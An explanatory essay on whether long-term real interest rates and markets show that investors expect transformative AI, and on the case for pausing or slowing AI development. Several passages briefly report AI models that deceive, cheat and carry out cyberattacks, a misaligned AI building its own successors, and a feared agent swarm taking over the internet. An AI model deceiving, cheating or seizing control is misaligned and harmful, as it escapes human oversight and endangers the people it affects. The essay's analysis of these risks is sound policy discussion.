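Suppose AI able to do virtually all cognitive work is three years away. After a fast takeoff, the world economy might soon grow by 30 percent a year. After a slow one, it might take a decade or more to reach that rate, as machines gradually took over mining, building and manufacturing. Without any takeoff, AI might add only half a percentage point to annual growth, as Cowen expects. Output and employment could look much the same in all three cases until AGI arrived. But people lend, invest and hire according to what they expect, so if enough of them believed AGI was that close, prices and behaviour should change years in advance.

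### The interest-rate argument

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should show whether investors expect such a change. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so savings become scarcer and the real rate rises. In the simplest version, the real rate is *r = ρ + σg*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how much people dislike having far more in some years than in others. The table sets *ρ* to 1 percent and *σ* to 1.

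| Expected growth | Annual rate | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| World growth as it is now | 3% | 4% |
| AI adds half a percentage point | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 5–6% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 31% |

Economists disagree about *σ*, and the usual estimates imply values from 0.5 to 5. Even at 0.5, growth of 30 percent would mean a real interest rate of 16 percent.

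These figures assume that everyone is certain about future growth. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because savings are worth most in the futures where people stay relatively poor. Suppose investors see an even chance of 3 percent and 30 percent annual growth over the next ten years. With the same *ρ* and *σ*, the ten-year real rate is about 10.5 percent, well below 17.5 percent, the midpoint of the rates implied by the two growth outcomes.

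Expecting a catastrophe also raises interest rates, since people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50 percent chance of going extinct within a year. If that person's income would otherwise stay the same, they would want to borrow at any rate below 100 percent. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

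High real rates would therefore be a sign that investors expected AI to transform the world, but wouldn't show whether they expected the result to be good. Nor would they show how fast investors expected the takeoff to be, as long as they expected people to be much richer, or dead, before the bonds matured. But if investors expected a takeoff to begin in three years and take another twenty to raise growth, 30-year rates would be affected much more than 10-year ones.

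In their forum post, Chow and colleagues also calculated how much particular forecasts should have raised the 30-year real interest rate at the time. A 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027 implied an increase of 13 percentage points, a 50 percent chance by 2032 implied 6.5, and a 20 percent chance by 2043 implied only 1.1. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, so they concluded that markets were firmly rejecting timelines of less than ten years.

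### Real rates in late 2026

Rates have risen a good deal since then. The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), up 1.06 points from a year earlier. Real Investment Advice put the 30-year real yield at 3.05 percent in mid-July, the highest since the Treasury brought the bond back in 2010. But the 30-year yield had reached 4.40 percent between 1998 and 2001, when hardly anyone expected AGI.

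Under the formula, a rise of 1.06 points would roughly correspond to investors going from ruling out explosive growth to giving it a chance of about 12 percent, assuming that it would start in three years or not at all and that nothing else affected rates. If superintelligence raised growth to 30 percent as soon as it arrived, Christiano's one-third chance of it arriving within a year would add about 3.7 points to the ten-year rate, even if there were no AI boom otherwise.

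AI expectations probably didn't cause the whole rise in ten-year rates. The economist Menzie Chinn found in *Is It Real?* (2026) that most of the increase since February was in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't explain most of it. A JPMorgan strategist quoted in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) thought investors might be anticipating a productivity boom. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) pointed instead to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments.

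Companies that borrow to build data centres push up interest rates even if they expect only good sales. AMRO, an economic research body for East and Southeast Asia, studied 14 bond issues by five big technology companies. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that real ten-year yields rose about 0.03 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days. If all 14 increases had lasted, they would add up to about 0.4 percentage points over nearly four years. AMRO warned that the true effect could be larger, because investors often see big deals coming.

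Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government debt for high long-term yields. Those yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, which is surprising if AI had been holding them up. But yields did drop during another fall in AI shares in October, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). That drop could mean that investors expected less growth from AI, or that they were frightened and bought government bonds for safety.

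The ten-year real Treasury yield rose soon after METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, from 2.63 percent on 6 November to 2.92 percent ten days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). But MarketWatch attributes that month's rise to fears that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to slow inflation. Over the past year, nominal two-year yields rose by 1.34 percentage points and nominal ten-year yields by only 0.96. If investors were expecting explosive growth to begin in a few years, the ten-year yield should have risen more.

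Share prices are harder to interpret. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) predicted that if investors saw AGI coming, companies it could replace would lose value while its suppliers gained. Something like this happened in early 2026, when shares in financial firms, property brokers and freight companies fell steeply, according to the asset manager Robeco. But investors would also sell those shares if they expected AI to automate only a few industries.

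### Why modest rates might not refute near AGI

Markets can only reflect what investors believe, and few investors may have thought seriously about explosive growth. In a February 2026 poll cited by Robeco, nearly 60 percent of economists said AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real rate, roughly the rate that keeps inflation stable. Chow and colleagues argued that anyone who knew better than the market could make a fortune. They gave the example of a bond fund that would lose about 60 percent of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points, producing a gain for anyone betting against it. They noted that Christiano had said publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. Between the end of 2022 and July 2026, the 30-year real rate rose by about 1.45 points, enough to cut such a fund's value by almost 30 percent. That bet would probably have made money,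 whatever caused the rise.

Betting on higher interest rates is still difficult, because rates can fall for years first and an investor who has borrowed to place the bet may run out of money. If takeoff takes weeks and ends in catastrophe, the market may never correct itself, and if it ends in abundance, the winnings may hardly matter. Market prices are therefore least useful as a warning of a sudden takeoff, which would also leave governments the least time to respond. Chow and colleagues point out that people who expect a catastrophe can borrow now and spend the money, perhaps on AI safety, without waiting for anyone else to agree.

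Another objection is that only a few people may get rich. Everyone else would then have good reason to keep saving, and those afraid of losing their jobs might save more. PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues that AI could lower real rates for years in this way, even if it eventually raises growth. Chow and colleagues answer that rich investors influence bond prices the most, and that the economy could not grow by 30 percent a year without benefiting most people. The second answer is weaker, because machines could produce most of the new output while their owners kept most of the income.

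Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that growth can take more than one form. If people had ten times as much of today's food and furniture, another dollar would be worth much less to them. But if AI creates things nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years, people may want to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep rates low in this way, as could a strong desire to be richer than one's neighbours. Neither would stop rates from rising if people expected extinction.

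Despite these objections, real rates of about 3 percent are still good evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon. They are much weaker evidence that it isn't coming, because investors could be wrong.

### Whether people who forecast near AGI act accordingly

A company that expects AI to replace researchers in 2027 could still have reason to hire them. If it is racing to automate its research, it needs people to finish the job, and an extra month's lead could be worth a great deal. Hiring researchers is therefore consistent with both short and long timelines.

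Spending is more informative, though it is still weak evidence about takeoff. If Anthropic's November revenue tripled twice, the company would earn about $730 billion a year, which could support its $895 billion of spending commitments without superintelligence. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) suggests that big technology companies' $1 trillion bet on AI might require productivity to nearly triple. Companies can also overspend because each fears falling behind, as railway companies did in the nineteenth century.

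AI companies' leaders have also asked for limits on their own industry. According to Semafor, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and that Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

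Sceptics suspect a commercial motive. When Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of protecting its lead or using fear as marketing. A willingness to accept a disadvantage its rivals don't share would distinguish sincere concern from a commercial motive. So far Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, but not to slowing down alone. A sincere company might make the same choice, because slowing down alone could let a less careful rival take the lead.

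Bets, such as the one Moll and Imas made on US growth, are a cleaner test in principle, but a refusal to bet can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will put a quarter of office workers out of work by 2030, and that money will be useless to her in half of those cases. If she bets that it will happen, she wins only one time in three in the futures where money still matters. So she should turn down an even bet and ask for odds of at least two to one, even though her forecast is sincere.

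The sceptic could avoid this problem by paying her $100 now and asking for $200 back in 2030 if there has been no wave of unemployment. If the chance of such a wave is 50 percent, she breaks even on average, ignoring ordinary interest, and she gets the money while it is still useful. People can also bet on events that come well before any takeoff, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did with the mathematics olympiad. Both kinds of bet show whether people mean what they say, but their forecasting records are better evidence of whether they are right.

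### Calls to pause or slow down

Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause together and an international agreement to follow. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that can take over their research, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. An AI with the wrong goals would then be building its own successors. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants a pause, lasting until alignment and security are much better.

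In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies keep training models rather than pause, but take enough time to make each one safe. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also concerned about the Hugging Face incident, and worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of AI agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the entire internet.

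Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This is the step that Anthropic is already committed to.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

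Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Gaining that much time would require a substantial slowdown. Suppose an AI that can take over research is one year away, and companies are progressing at twice the old pace. Returning to the old pace would add a year. Adding two years would require slowing to two-thirds of the old pace.

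Amodei's third step resembles a British government proposal. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. That schedule would be quick for diplomacy, but if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, AI could be taking over AI research while governments were still negotiating.

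A badly designed pause might make takeoff faster. If companies stop training models but keep buying chips, they will have far more computing power when they start again. A pause that also limited the computing power used for research would reduce this danger, though governments would find it harder to arrange.

### If the effects are slow, or the alarm is false

People who expect slow effects have good reasons to prefer adaptation. If businesses take decades to reorganise around AI, governments can watch which jobs disappear and which safeguards fail, and respond to problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm whatever its source. Hospitals, for example, can prepare for cyberattacks without predicting when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that strict controls would concentrate AI in a few hands, which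 could make a failure there more damaging.

The cost of an unnecessary pause depends on how much AI would have added to economic growth. If it would have added half a percentage point a year, a one-year pause would leave world output about 0.5 percent lower from then on, or about $550 billion a year at the economy's present size. Even if a catastrophe is counted only as lost output, leaving out the deaths, the pause would be worth it if it reduced the chance of losing all output by more than half a percentage point.

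If AI were about to raise growth from 3 percent to 30, the same delay would leave output about a fifth lower for as long as the boom lasted. Someone who valued every extra dollar equally would accept that loss only if the delay cut the risk of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points. Most people value extra money less as they get richer, so a much smaller reduction in risk would be enough for them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models this kind of choice, found that the answer is extremely sensitive to how averse people are to risk. But even under fairly conservative assumptions, it concluded that society was investing far too little in AI safety.

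A pause would do harm beyond the lost output. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right about the cures, many people would die because of a year's delay. A false alarm would also make people less likely to listen to the next warning, and countries that ignored the pause could catch up.

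### Plans for either speed

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it depends on something decisive happening that year. Both conditions matter because fast and slow takeoffs call for different preparations.

| Measure | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or slowdown | Most useful before AI takes over AI research | Buys time, and governments can adjust it as effects appear | Mostly delays useful products |
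| Evaluators inside AI companies | Possibly the only outside warning | One of several warnings | Small cost, some safety benefit |
| International agreement | Needed before the takeoff begins | Time to negotiate and test verification | Less urgent |
| Retraining and income support | May come too late to help | Very useful | Useful on a smaller scale |
| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Useful only if already in place | Useful throughout | Still useful |

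Of these measures, retraining depends most on a slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will arrive before businesses have finished adopting AI of roughly human ability. In that case, a worker who spent three years retraining might find that AI could do the new job too. Income support is more flexible, because a government can pass a law now that raises payments automatically if unemployment exceeds a certain level, and the law costs little if that never happens.

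Governments can also prepare for a slowdown without stopping any training runs yet. They can work out how to monitor large runs and decide who has the authority to stop one. A country that has done this could act within weeks, whereas one that waits for proof of a fast takeoff might need a year to pass the necessary law. The preparation would cost money even if nobody ever used it, but far less than a pause would.

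The harder problem is deciding when to use those tools. A company can approach a threshold months before outsiders find out, as Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration shows. A rule based only on unemployment or economic growth would take effect even later, since neither has changed much so far. Governments would need regular internal figures from AI companies on how fast research is going, and would have to decide in advance what pace requires them to act.
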